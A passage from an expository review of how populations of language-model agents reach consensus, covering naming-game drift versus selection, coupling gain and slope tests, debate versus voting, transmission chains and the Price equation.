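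None of the models showed a statistically significant preference in its first choice, when its memory was empty. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that populations of all four nevertheless developed a bias. The evidence is overwhelming for the three Llama models but not for Claude, whose runs split 26 to 14. Drift would produce a split at least that uneven 8 percent of the time. Drift could also explain Llama 3's result with another pair of letters, F and J, where it settled on F in 24 of 40 runs (*p* = 0.27).

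A second test supports this reading. Flint Ashery and colleagues let a group agree on one letter, then added agents that always gave the other. With Claude, five such agents could overturn either letter. With Llama 2, it took eleven to overturn Q and sixteen to overturn M.

### How neutral agents form a biased group

Llama 3.1 has no clear preference between Q and M at first, yet its groups always choose M. The bias comes from how the model responds to earlier results. After a match it repeats the letter, and after a mismatch it usually switches to its partner's letter, whichever letter that is, so the two letters are still about level at the second choice, with M at 48.7 percent.

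The difference appears after two mismatches. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M, chooses M next 84.8 percent of the time. If it treated the letters alike, it would choose Q 84.8 percent of the time after the same sequence with the letters swapped, but it does so only 45.1 percent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories at this stage, the probability of choosing M is 56.3 percent. Later partners therefore meet M more often, match on it more often and repeat it.

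Asking an agent for its first choice is therefore not enough to show that a group will be neutral. A researcher also has to test the agent with the memories it could acquire. This effect can occur in a raw language model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. When Flint Ashery and colleagues tested the raw version of Llama 3.1 on two random strings of characters, its preference for one string rose from 50.6 percent at the first choice to 63.0 percent at the second.

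### Could the models be repeating what they have read?

Naming games may appear in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models a description of the game used by Flint Ashery and colleagues, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered correctly that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the whole group would agree. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the agents may only be reproducing results from the scientific literature. They also object that the simulation code cuts an agent's list of words down to the last one that matched, which makes further matches likely by construction.

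Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that cutting the list is a standard part of the game and treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why one wins more often. They also asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. If agents followed the textbook advice and stuck to their first successful word, the group would not reach agreement, because different pairs match on different words first. Groups abandoned established words when a committed minority kept using another, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on Q switched to M even without such a minority.

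The reply is convincing about which word wins, because knowing that coordination games end in agreement would not lead an agent to choose M over Q. The reply is less conclusive about why the groups agree at all, since a model could know the general pattern and still respond to its partners. Flint Ashery and colleagues say this is hard to test conclusively. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) helpfully changes the payoffs of famous games so that the familiar answer is no longer the best one. A model that only repeated what it had read would keep giving that answer.

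The objection matters less for telling drift from selection than for claims about human-like societies. If training makes a model lean towards M, that lean is a bias, and repeated runs are meant to detect it.

### Why sampled messages lead to agreement

Tanaka worked out how much agreement to expect when agents have no bias, using a model in which each agent holds a probability for every label. An agent might start at 50 percent for A and 50 percent for B. Each interaction then has three steps:

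1. Pick a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker draws a label at random from its own probabilities and sends it.
3. The listener moves its probabilities a fraction *α* of the way towards that label, while the speaker stays as it was.

With an adaptation rate *α* of 0.2, a listener that has a 50 percent chance of saying A and then hears A moves to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60 percent. The first speaker had no reason to say A instead of B, but the listener treated its choice as evidence and may now pass it on. If speakers sent their probabilities instead of a label, the listener would receive "50 percent each" and stay at 50 percent, as would a whole group that started there.

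Sampling alone drives the group towards agreement because moves in either direction make it less evenly split. Suppose twenty agents each give two labels a probability of 50 percent. The first message moves one listener by 10 points, which moves the group average by half a point, up or down with equal probability. The expected average is still 50 percent. But *U*, the sum of the squares of the two labels' average probabilities, rises from 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to 0.505² + 0.495² = 0.50005 in either case. In general, a move of size *δ* in a random direction raises *U* by 2*δ*² on average. *U* keeps rising on average until every agent is certain of the same label, when it equals 1.

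For *K* labels that start level, the first message raises *U* by

(*α*²/(*mN*²)) × (1 − 1/*K*),

where *N* is the number of agents and *m* is the number of labels in each message. With *m* draws, the message is closer to the speaker's actual probabilities, so it contains less luck. If the agents remain fairly similar to one another, *U* after *t* interactions is about

1 − (1 − 1/*K*) × e^(−*α*²*t*/(*mN*²)).

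For the twenty agents, *U* reaches 0.82 after about 10,000 interactions, or 500 rounds. They drift much more slowly than the twenty agents who copied outright, because each message moves a listener only a fifth of the way. Tanaka's proof that the group eventually agrees covers only the case where *α* is 1 and listeners copy outright. For smaller values of *α*, the evidence comes from simulations.

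### When a small bias starts to decide the outcome

Now suppose speakers have a slight bias *h* towards A, which multiplies the odds of saying A by e^*h*. For small values, *h* plays the same role as the strength of selection *s*. From an even start, A wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−*mNh*/*α*)).

The change from drift to selection occurs at around *α*/(*m*|*h*|) agents. With *α* = 0.2, *m* = 1 and *h* = 0.01, that is 20 agents. The last column of the table gives the number of runs a researcher needs for at least about an 80 percent chance of rejecting drift at the 5 percent level:

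| Agents | Runs won by A | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | about 200 |
| 20 | 73% | about 37 |
| 100 | 99% | 6 |

Ten runs with eight agents would therefore usually miss this bias, while six runs with 100 agents would usually reveal it, although each run would take much longer. Varying the group size also tests for selection, because the win rate depends on group size under selection but not under drift.

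The formula is Kimura's for an even start, with *mN*/*α* in place of the number of agents, so *mN*/*α* acts as the effective population size. Twenty agents that move a fifth of the way towards each message drift like 100 agents that copy outright. Doubling the step to two fifths would lower A's chance of winning from 73 to 62 percent, while keeping the step at a fifth and sending five labels per message would raise it to 99 percent.

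The formula works best when *α* is small. When *α* is 1, a listener becomes certain after one message, and multiplying the odds of a speaker that is already certain has no effect. The bias would then stop mattering after the first few exchanges, but the formula would still include its effect.

Researchers can estimate *α* without running a whole group. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes measuring how far an agent's answers shift when a peer argues for one of them. If an agent answers A half the time at first, and 60 percent of the time after one message arguing for A, it has moved a fifth of the way to always answering A, so *α* is 0.2.

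### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested the theory on groups of 2 to 32 agents that had to name an object called "ref_07" with one of three meaningless five-letter words. Each agent saw the last ten labels it had received. Agents earned no points for matching, and the code did not shorten any list of words, so Barrie and Törnberg's objection about the code does not apply. But the prompt mentioned choosing a name for the same thing repeatedly, so a model could still have recognised the type of game.

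Both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much as the theory predicts. As group size *N* increased, early drift fell roughly as 1/*N*², and the number of interactions before agreement grew roughly as *N*². For each model, a single value of *α* fitted the curves for all group sizes well. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents and ten labels, early drift also fell as 1/*m* when the number of labels per message, *m*, rose from one to four.

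The evidence about time to agreement is the weakest. Each combination of model and size had only five runs, and every run stopped after 30 interactions per agent. The averages include only runs that ended in agreement, which leaves out the slowest ones. Because larger groups need more interactions per agent, the omission probably makes them look faster than they are.

In another experiment, GPT-4o agents chose between the labels Dog and Cat. The winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but was consistently Cat in groups of 800. A later version of the work, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adds a prompt in which agents choose between municipal budget plans with neutral codes. This choice is closer to a real decision, but still has no correct answer.

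### One model, many group sizes

The group behind the letter experiments studied a much wider range of sizes in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026). They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of model agents many times would have been too expensive, so they measured each model's probability of choosing each word given each of the 1,365 memories an agent could have, then simulated agents that drew their choices from those probabilities. In smaller groups, the simulations closely matched the results of running the models directly.

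For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the more successful word was "African":

| Agents | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Tanaka's theory predicts this kind of change, but the change here is more gradual. If the formula is set to give 72.0 percent for ten agents, it gives 57 percent for three and 99.99 percent for 100. One likely reason for the difference is that the formula leaves out how these agents score points for matching and tend to follow whichever word is ahead. An early lucky lead can therefore decide the outcome even in a fairly large group.

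A group's preference often differed from its members'. With some pairs, interaction strengthened a preference that single agents already had. With others, including "White" and "African" for GPT-4o, neutral agents formed a biased group. Sometimes the group reversed its members' preference. Llama agents asked alone preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Single Phi, Qwen, GPT and Llama agents had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Phi and Qwen agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

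The population size at which one word won every run ranged from two agents (Llama, with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (Qwen, with "Black" and "White"). Flint and colleagues also tested a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices. Neutral agents again formed biased groups, and the bias grew with group size, but the team has not yet established whether reversals also occur in this version.

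For some pairs of words, agreement on either word is stable once a group reaches it. A large initial majority might then preserve the word that usually loses, as with strong conformity.

### Unfinished runs and other traps

In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, large groups of Llama agents often failed to settle between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Researchers should report such runs instead of discarding them, because the discarded runs may not be a random sample. Large groups took longer to agree on the less favoured word than on the favoured one, so a time limit would remove more of the less favoured word's wins and exaggerate the bias. Suppose A would win 60 of 100 runs and B 40, but all of A's wins and only half of B's come before the limit. A would then win 60 of the 80 finished runs, or 75 percent.

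*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) had a less serious case. The plan was 20 runs for each of 24 combinations of network and memory length, but some runs failed because the model provider had technical faults. The study kept 18 runs per combination, 432 in all, so that every combination had equal weight. Discarding runs is safer here because the faults had nothing to do with what the agents chose. With two labels and 18 runs, one label must win at least 14 times before drift can be rejected.

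Results from one sampling temperature may not carry over to another, because temperature can change how long runs take, and not always in the same direction. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, ran groups of 150 agents on three small models at temperatures from 0.05 to 2. Llama 3.1 8B took longer to agree at high temperatures, but Phi-3 14B took longer at low ones. At 0.05, the Phi-3 agents rarely dropped old words from their lists, and the group still had about seven words in use after 90,000 interactions. At 2, the lists shrank to about one word per agent within roughly 10,000 interactions.

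The runs must also be independent. Repeating a run at temperature zero with the same pairings replays it, so ten identical winners would count as one. Agents that can search notes from an earlier run may copy the belief that won it. The network should also stay the same across runs, unless its effect is being studied. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), for example, puts simulated agents based on the four models from Flint and colleagues into different networks.

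Shuffling the order of the options removes any advantage from being first on the list, but models can still favour some words over others. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* found that the models' bias in its naming game depended on the label, not on its place in the list.

### A repeatable winner need not be true

No label is correct in a naming game, yet the label M won all 40 runs with two of the models. Repeated wins therefore show that something favours a claim, but not that the claim is true. In games that mixed models of different strength, *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that the stronger model's preferred label took over. Larger models stuck more firmly to the majority label in their memory, which was enough for their preferred label to win even though no label was correct.

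The same can happen with the software library. If twenty agents settle on version 4 in ten runs out of ten, random drift is a very poor explanation. But the agents would also do this if their training data repeated an old mistake about version 4. A larger group would settle on the same answer more consistently without being more accurate, and a reversal like the one with Llama could even lead a group to reject the right answer that its members would give alone.

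A true claim can also lose by chance. If agents lean towards the correct version with an *h* of only 0.01, a group of eight with an *α* of 0.2 will settle on the wrong one in 40 percent of runs. All eight agents will agree at the end of every run, so an operator who runs the group only once cannot tell from their agreement whether they settled on the correct version.

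## Telling correctness from appeal and from what the models already believed

Repeated runs can rule out chance as the reason the twenty coding agents settle on version 4, but the agents might still settle on it because it is correct, because it is appealing, or because the models already leaned toward it. Frequency counts, turnover and adoption curves cannot separate these causes, because they don't measure whether a claim is true or how an agent worded it. To find the cause, a researcher has to vary truth and wording separately.

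### Crossing truth with wording

Suppose a researcher picks forty functions that disappeared from real software libraries and writes four messages about each. Two name the right version and two name the same wrong version. One message in each pair is plain, and the other adds a vivid story. Each agent reads one message and then answers which version removed the function. With five agents per message, there are 200 answers for each combination. This invented table gives the share of agents that repeated the version they had read, followed by the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

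| | Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| True | 30% (−0.85) | 45% (−0.20) |
| False | 15% (−1.73) | 30% (−0.85) |

Log-odds suit this comparison because a preference in copying multiplies the odds of adoption, which means adding to the log-odds. Truth raises the log-odds by 0.89 for plain messages and 0.65 for vivid ones. Vividness raises them by 0.65 for true messages and 0.89 for false ones. Truth and vividness therefore have the same average effect, 0.77, which multiplies the odds of adoption by about 2.2. If the answers are independent, the 95 percent interval for each average effect is about 0.45 to 1.09 in log-odds.

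Comparing only two of the four cells would mislead. Agents adopt plain true messages and vivid false ones equally often, which would suggest truth makes no difference. The odds of adoption are 4.6 times as high for vivid true messages as for plain false ones, but truth accounts for only half of that gap on the log scale.

The truth effect may still come from prior pull. Suppose the researcher also asks agents that have read no message, and that they name the right version 20 percent of the time and the chosen wrong version 10 percent of the time. The gap in log-odds between these baselines is 0.81, about the same as the truth effect of 0.77. Reading a message raises the log-odds of true claims by 0.86 on average and those of false claims by 0.91, so the agents give true messages no extra weight. They adopt true claims more often because they already lean towards them. Prior pull cannot explain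 the effect of vividness this way, because each version appears equally often in both wordings.

Using invented libraries removes most of the influence of what the models already believed. The researcher can write two copies of a fictional library, one that removes a function in version 3 and one that removes it in version 4, and give each copy to half of the agents. The claim "Removed in version 4" is true for one group and false for the other, so a general bias toward the number 4 cancels out. The researcher can also let half of the agents in each group open the code to see whether checking matters. If being true helps the claim only among agents with access, that advantage must come from checking.

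Swapping the answer labels guards against another bias, towards or against a label itself. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, randomly assigned the correct answer for each mathematics question to one of two options. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents still drifted away from one option regardless of its content. The share of groups that favoured it fell from 39 to 16 percent over eight rounds of messages.

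The vivid wording should not add evidence, but the story about the security hole does. A security hole is a good reason to remove a function, so an agent that believes the story may be reasoning sensibly. A story about an engineer's ruined weekend would be a better test of appeal. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes a similar precaution in an experiment with 1,080 people in chains of three. The attractive and neutral versions of each story differed in a single detail, such as whether a hospital outbreak came from contaminated faeces.

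The same writer should also produce both the true and the false messages. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, some described by people and others by models. The models favoured the items with model-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If a model wrote the true messages and people wrote the false ones, a researcher could mistake this preference for a preference for true messages.

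The competing claims must also get equal exposure. In the example, each agent reads one message, but in a longer run, vivid posts may attract more replies and stay at the top of the page, so later agents see them more often. To measure preference alone, the researcher can show every agent the same number of messages for each claim, in random order and without vote counts. The researcher can then measure how much extra exposure adds by doing a separate run with the normal ranking.

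### The coupling gain and the slope test

The crossed design measures individual choices, but agents' prior beliefs can also shape the consensus a group reaches. Yang (2026) developed a test for this in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, in which agents rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, read other agents' ratings and revise their own.

Yang first measured how far one agent moves towards another by showing an agent a neighbour's rating, varying that rating and plotting the agent's revised rating against it. The slope is the coupling gain, γ. An agent with a γ of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a γ of 1 adopts the neighbour's rating. When the neighbour's rating rises from 20 to 80, DeepSeek V4 Pro (γ = 0.43) raises its own by about 26 points and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.15) by only nine. Qwen3.7 Max (0.28), Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.25) and GPT-5.5 (0.18) fall in between.

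Rewording the prompt hardly changed these values of γ. Replacing the neighbour's opinion with an impersonal number also made little difference. In the same test, DeepSeek's γ was 0.50 with the number and 0.47 with the neighbour's opinion. Yang concludes that γ measures a response to evidence in general, but it could also reflect anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards any number shown.

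In the group test, the researcher starts several groups at different average ratings and plots each group's final average against its starting average. If the agents only average one another's opinions, each group stays near its starting average, so the slope is 1. If prior pull decides the outcome, all groups end at the same average, so the slope is 0.

The intermediate values come from a short calculation. Suppose each agent's new rating gives weight γ to its neighbours, weight η to the answer *p* that its training favours, and the remaining weight to its own starting rating. If no agent has more influence than another, the group average stops changing at the value *m* where

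*m* = γ*m* + η*p* + (1 − γ − η)*m*₀,

and *m*₀ is the starting average. Solving for *m* gives

*m* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*, with κ = η/(1 − γ).

The slope is therefore 1 − κ. If γ is 0.4 and η is 0.3, κ is 0.5. When *p* is 20, a group that starts at 80 ends at 50, and one that starts at 40 ends at 30. A pull of 0.3 on each agent becomes a pull of 0.5 on the group because agents also hear the favoured answer from one another.

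### Results by model and by claim

Yang tested six claims on groups of four models. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, the final average stayed within 1.5 points of the starting average. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, the average fell by 28 points with Claude, 27 with GPT-5.5 and 6.5 with DeepSeek. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the average fell by 46 points with Claude and GPT-5.5 and by 18 with DeepSeek. Gemini's averages barely moved on any claim.

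The formula's prediction for the flat-Earth claim closely matched the measured result. Claude's slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1 and the group's average rating should have fallen from 48 to about 2, the rating Claude gives alone. The predicted fall was therefore 46 points, and the measured fall was 46.2.

The rule for classifying results is less convincing. Yang calls a result an artifact of the model if the 95 percent interval for the shift excludes zero. DeepSeek's shift of 6.5 ± 1.8 points on vaccines would count under this rule, but Yang describes it as averaging. So would Claude's negligible shift of 0.7 points on nuclear power. The size of the slope is a better guide.

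Ratings cannot fall below 0, so groups pushed towards a false claim's natural rating could also bunch together at the end of the scale. To rule this out, Yang used numerical facts with answers well inside the scale and started groups as low as 15 and as high as 90. These are the slopes:

| Model | Earth's surface covered by water (71%) | Water in the human body (60%) | Oxygen in air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
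| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups reached the right number from both directions, which the limits of the scale cannot explain. Gemini groups mostly stayed where they started. Each slope comes from only three repetitions, so the intermediate values are uncertain.

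The coupling gain γ predicted group behavior poorly. When six agents exchanged written opinions, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups came close to agreement, while the DeepSeek groups stayed split even though DeepSeek has the highest γ. Yang predicted the results better by measuring how far an agent's opinion moved after it read several written opinions together. Across sixteen models, this measure correlated at −0.70 with the disagreement left at the end. An analyst should therefore measure influence in the same format and group size as the discussion under study.

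### When an "artifact" is the right answer

In 2023, Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues simulated opinion dynamics in networks of language-model agents. According to Yang, they attributed the agents' consensus to an inherent bias towards accuracy. Yang argues that this explanation combines two effects, averaging on debatable claims and the pull of the models' prior beliefs on settled facts, and that the mix differs between models. The evidence, which comes from new groups of newer models, shows that a bias towards accuracy is not universal, but it does not establish what happened in the original simulations.

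Yang calls slopes near 1 "real" consensus and slopes near 0 artifacts. These labels suit the question of whether agents influenced one another, but they can mislead readers about whether the consensus is true. The Claude groups rejected a flat Earth wherever they started, so their correct answer counts as an artifact. A Gemini group that started out mostly agreeing that the Earth is flat would have ended that way, and Yang's labels would make that false belief a real consensus. Perhaps the Gemini agents treated their assigned opinions as roles to play.

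In the Claude groups, the correct answer prevailed because the agents already knew it and would have given it alone, not because it spread between them. If they had all learned the same wrong answer in training, the slope would also have been 0.

A slope of 0 does not separate prior pull from checking either, because agents that look up the share of oxygen in air will also reach 21 percent from any starting point. To tell them apart, the researcher can compare the group's final answer with the answers single agents give with and without access to a reference. For a fact newer than the training data, only agents with access should reach the right answer reliably.

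Models' prior beliefs can also decide questions that have no right answer. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues had 20 networked Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. They compared the results with the DeGroot model, in which agents repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions and reach a consensus at a weighted average of the starting opinions, with more weight on well-connected agents.

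The agents usually came close to agreement, but often not on the opinion the model predicted. When Yazici and colleagues sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the agents were biased in favour.

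The model did predict how fast disagreement shrank. Disagreement should halve every ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is a number between −1 and 1 that comes from the network's pattern of influence and is closer to 0 in better-connected networks. With a λ₂ of 0.8, that is about every three rounds. The measured times closely followed this formula. Agents can therefore converge at the speed of pure averaging while prior pull determines where they end up, so a good fit to the speed is weak evidence about the cause of the outcome.

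Unlike Yang's Gemini groups, these did not average faithfully. The model versions and message formats differ, but the length of the discussion may matter too, since Yang's lasted only a few rounds. If each round moves a group 5 percent of the remaining distance towards the answer the model favours, the group will have covered 19 percent of the original distance after four rounds and 98 percent after 80. A short test can therefore miss a bias that determines the outcome of a long discussion.

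### Does debate favour the right answer?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that debate by itself leaves agents' expected belief in the right answer unchanged, although it is meant to favor correct answers by letting agents examine one another's reasons. Their model is close to random copying. Each agent keeps a score for every possible answer, gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total score, and adds one point to an answer's score each time it reads that answer.

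Suppose five agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. Each agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one point for each answer it reads. On average three are right, which brings the scores to six and four, still 60 percent. If all five happen to be right, belief in the right answer rises to 80 percent, and if only one is right, it falls to 40 percent. These changes cancel out on average, so the expected next value equals the present value. Such a process is called a martingale. The share of a claim in the neutral model behaves the same way. The result holds when an agent's own belief equals the average belief of those it reads.

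Voting, by contrast, does help. If the five agents vote before debating, the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one round of debate, this drops to 66.7 percent. By then the agents have all read the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, with five agents in each group:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
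|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

They also report that the agents' individual accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. The Qwen agents' results on arithmetic fit the theory less well. Their vote was right 99 percent of the time before debate, 76 percent after two rounds in which every agent read all the others, and 67 percent after five rounds. A single agent scored 81 percent. Neutral copying makes agents' answers more alike, which can remove the advantage of voting, but here it should not push the vote below a single agent's accuracy, so some debates apparently favoured wrong answers.

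The theorem describes agents that count answers without examining them. In the example, if the agents gave each right answer 1.5 points instead of one, three right answers out of five would raise belief from 60 to 65 percent. This is selection for correctness, and it breaks the martingale. Choi and colleagues created an extreme version by not letting agents change an answer once it was right, which requires someone who already knows the answers. After five rounds, accuracy on a formal logic test was 68 percent, compared with 50 percent in ordinary debate.

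Several replies propose more practical ways to get the same advantage. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents state their confidence and confidence correlates with correctness. It also recommends more varied initial answers, which give the debate a better start but leave the debate itself neutral. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise the answers they read, and belief moves towards the truth if those private criticisms favour the right answer.

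*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. One of these conditions concerns a correct answer at the start. *When Debate Helps* (2026) also treats the martingale as the baseline and reports a setting where debate beat voting. Even in that setting, the group missed some correct answers that one of its agents had proposed.

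Each of these replies changes one of the theorem's assumptions, so none of them refutes it, but they make it useful as a test. If average individual accuracy rises during debate by more than chance allows, something other than neutral copying favours the right answers. It could be good arguments, greater confidence in correct answers, or the pull of the models' prior beliefs.

### Accuracy and politics in the same groups

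El and colleagues saw such a rise when they studied 9,600 groups of 32 agents based on four fairly small models. Some groups answered mathematics questions with two options, and others responded to political statements. The researchers told each agent which neighbours it tended to agree with and which it tended to disagree with. For all four models, groups changed from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse.

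El and colleagues then estimated how strongly each neighbour influenced an agent. Friendly neighbours with the right answer had 11 to 17 percent more influence than those with the wrong one, depending on the model. Agents moved away from unfriendly neighbours' answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. El and colleagues regard both differences as signs of truth-seeking.

But an agent's own lean could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has ten friendly neighbours, each of which adds 1 to the log-odds of its own answer, and the agent itself leans towards the right answer by 2. An agent with the same neighbours but no lean would make identical choices if it gave right neighbours a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8. For example, seven right neighbours and three wrong ones give the right answer log-odds of 6 in both cases. El and colleagues' model includes a lean for each agent,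 estimated from its assigned persona and the question, but this solves the problem only if the estimate is accurate. The answers that agents gave before reading any messages would provide an independent measure of the lean.

Conversation also moved groups of three models to the right on the political statements. These statements have no answer key, so correctness cannot explain the shift. The share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75 to 96 percent for Gemma 3n, from 52 to 67 percent for Qwen3.5 9B and from 30 to 37 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini's groups started on the left and still moved right, so the direction of movement does not follow from the initial answers. Since conversation can move groups in a consistent direction even when there is no truth to find, a consistent move towards the truth is not enough to show that agents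 recognised it.

### What models keep when they retell a story

Researchers study appeal with transmission chains, in which one agent rewrites a text, the next rewrites the result, and so on. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to shorten each text repeatedly, usually three times, and recorded which details survived.

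ChatGPT retained threat-related statements 52 percentage points more often than other statements. The difference was 32 points for social information over other information, 12 points for negative over positive events, and 6 points for details that matched gender stereotypes over details that contradicted them. People had shown similar preferences. Most of the information loss occurred in the first step of the chain, so a single summary can show the bias. The experiment had only five chains for each text and used a model from January 2023.

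Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains of 50 steps with 20 different starting texts. They measured properties such as toxicity, positivity and length, then fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one. The method resembles Yang's slope test. Suppose positivity, on a scale from −1 to 1, follows the line

final = 0.4 + 0.2 × initial.

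Texts that start at −1 end at 0.2, and texts that start at 1 end at 0.6. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 0.4, so the value it leaves unchanged is 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Perez and colleagues call such a value an attractor, and a flatter line means a stronger attractor. They found that attraction was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

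In newer chains, strong emotion was a disadvantage. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, asked Gemini 3.0 Flash agents to pass on the important parts of a message a hundred times. A post about a career change, full of capital letters and exclamation marks, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain, all ended up moderately confident. An analyst therefore can't assume that what people find vivid will also appeal to agents. Whether it does may depend on the model, the instructions and the kind of vividness.

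A claim's appeal also depends on what it competes with. Ghafouri and Ferrara used arguments about housing and campus speech, half of which they classed as strong by human standards. When a text contained four arguments, 25 percent of the key ideas in the strong ones survived, compared with 14 percent in the weak ones. When a text contained only one argument, the gap was small for housing and slightly reversed for campus speech. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well. A claim may therefore seem to have no advantage when tested alone but still survive better than others when agents have to choose what to keep.

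### Separating adoption from alteration

A group's messages can become more vivid because agents choose vivid messages to copy, or because they add drama to the messages they copy. Only the first process is selection among messages. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of cultural-evolution experiments, describes studies of both processes, some about which information people pass on and others about how learners gradually reshape it.

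The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, splits the total change into these two parts:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × *d*)/*W*.

Here *z* is a feature of a message, such as its vividness, *w* is the number of times the message is copied, *W* is the average of *w*, *d* is the average difference in *z* between the copies and the original, and E is the average over all the original messages. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if messages with more of the feature are copied more often. The first term measures selective adoption, and the second measures alteration.

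For correctness, *z* can be 1 for a true message and 0 for a false one. Suppose an agent network starts with five true and five false messages. Agents make 12 copies of the true ones and 8 of the false ones, so adoption alone would raise the true share from 50 to 60 percent. But they garble three of the true copies, for example by shortening "deprecated in version 3, removed in version 4" to "removed in version 3", and correct one of the false copies. That leaves 10 true copies out of 20, or 50 percent. The adoption term (+10 percentage points) and the alteration term (−10) cancel, so the true share alone reveals neither effect.

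The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the cause, and luck can contribute to either term. If agents picked messages at random, the true ones would receive at least 12 of the 20 copies 25 percent of the time. To test for luck, the analyst can shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among the original messages many times and count how often the shuffled labels give an adoption term at least as large as the real one.

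In a simple transmission chain, each text is copied exactly once, so *w* never varies and the adoption term is zero. All the change in the emotional posts was therefore alteration. The units can also be the details within a text. A detail then has a *w* of 1 if it survives and 0 if it disappears. By this measure, ChatGPT's preference for threats counts as selective adoption.

The details a model keeps and the details it adds can also have opposite effects. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* counted newly invented details, which Acerbi and Stubbersfield did not, and found that ChatGPT kept the emotional tone of stories stable. It suggests that models may selectively keep negative details while adding new content that balances them. A study that measured only retained details would miss the added content.

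To use the equation on a log, the analyst needs to know which message each copy came from. This is easy when an agent quotes or replies to a post, but harder when it has read ten similar ones. In an experiment, the researcher can show each agent two messages and ask it either to forward one unchanged or to write its own version. Forwarding measures only which message the agent adopts, while rewriting also captures how the agent changes it.

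### Comparing true and false claims of equal reach

Sometimes the only evidence is a record of claims that have already spread. A large 2018 study of Twitter found that false news travelled farther and through longer chains of sharing than true news. Large cascades tend to have longer chains simply because they are large, so the longer chains may not mean that falsehoods spread in a different way.

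Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false stories with equal numbers of shares and found that the differences in cascade shape almost disappeared. False stories were more infectious, meaning each exposure led to more sharing, but otherwise they seemed to spread in the same way as true ones.

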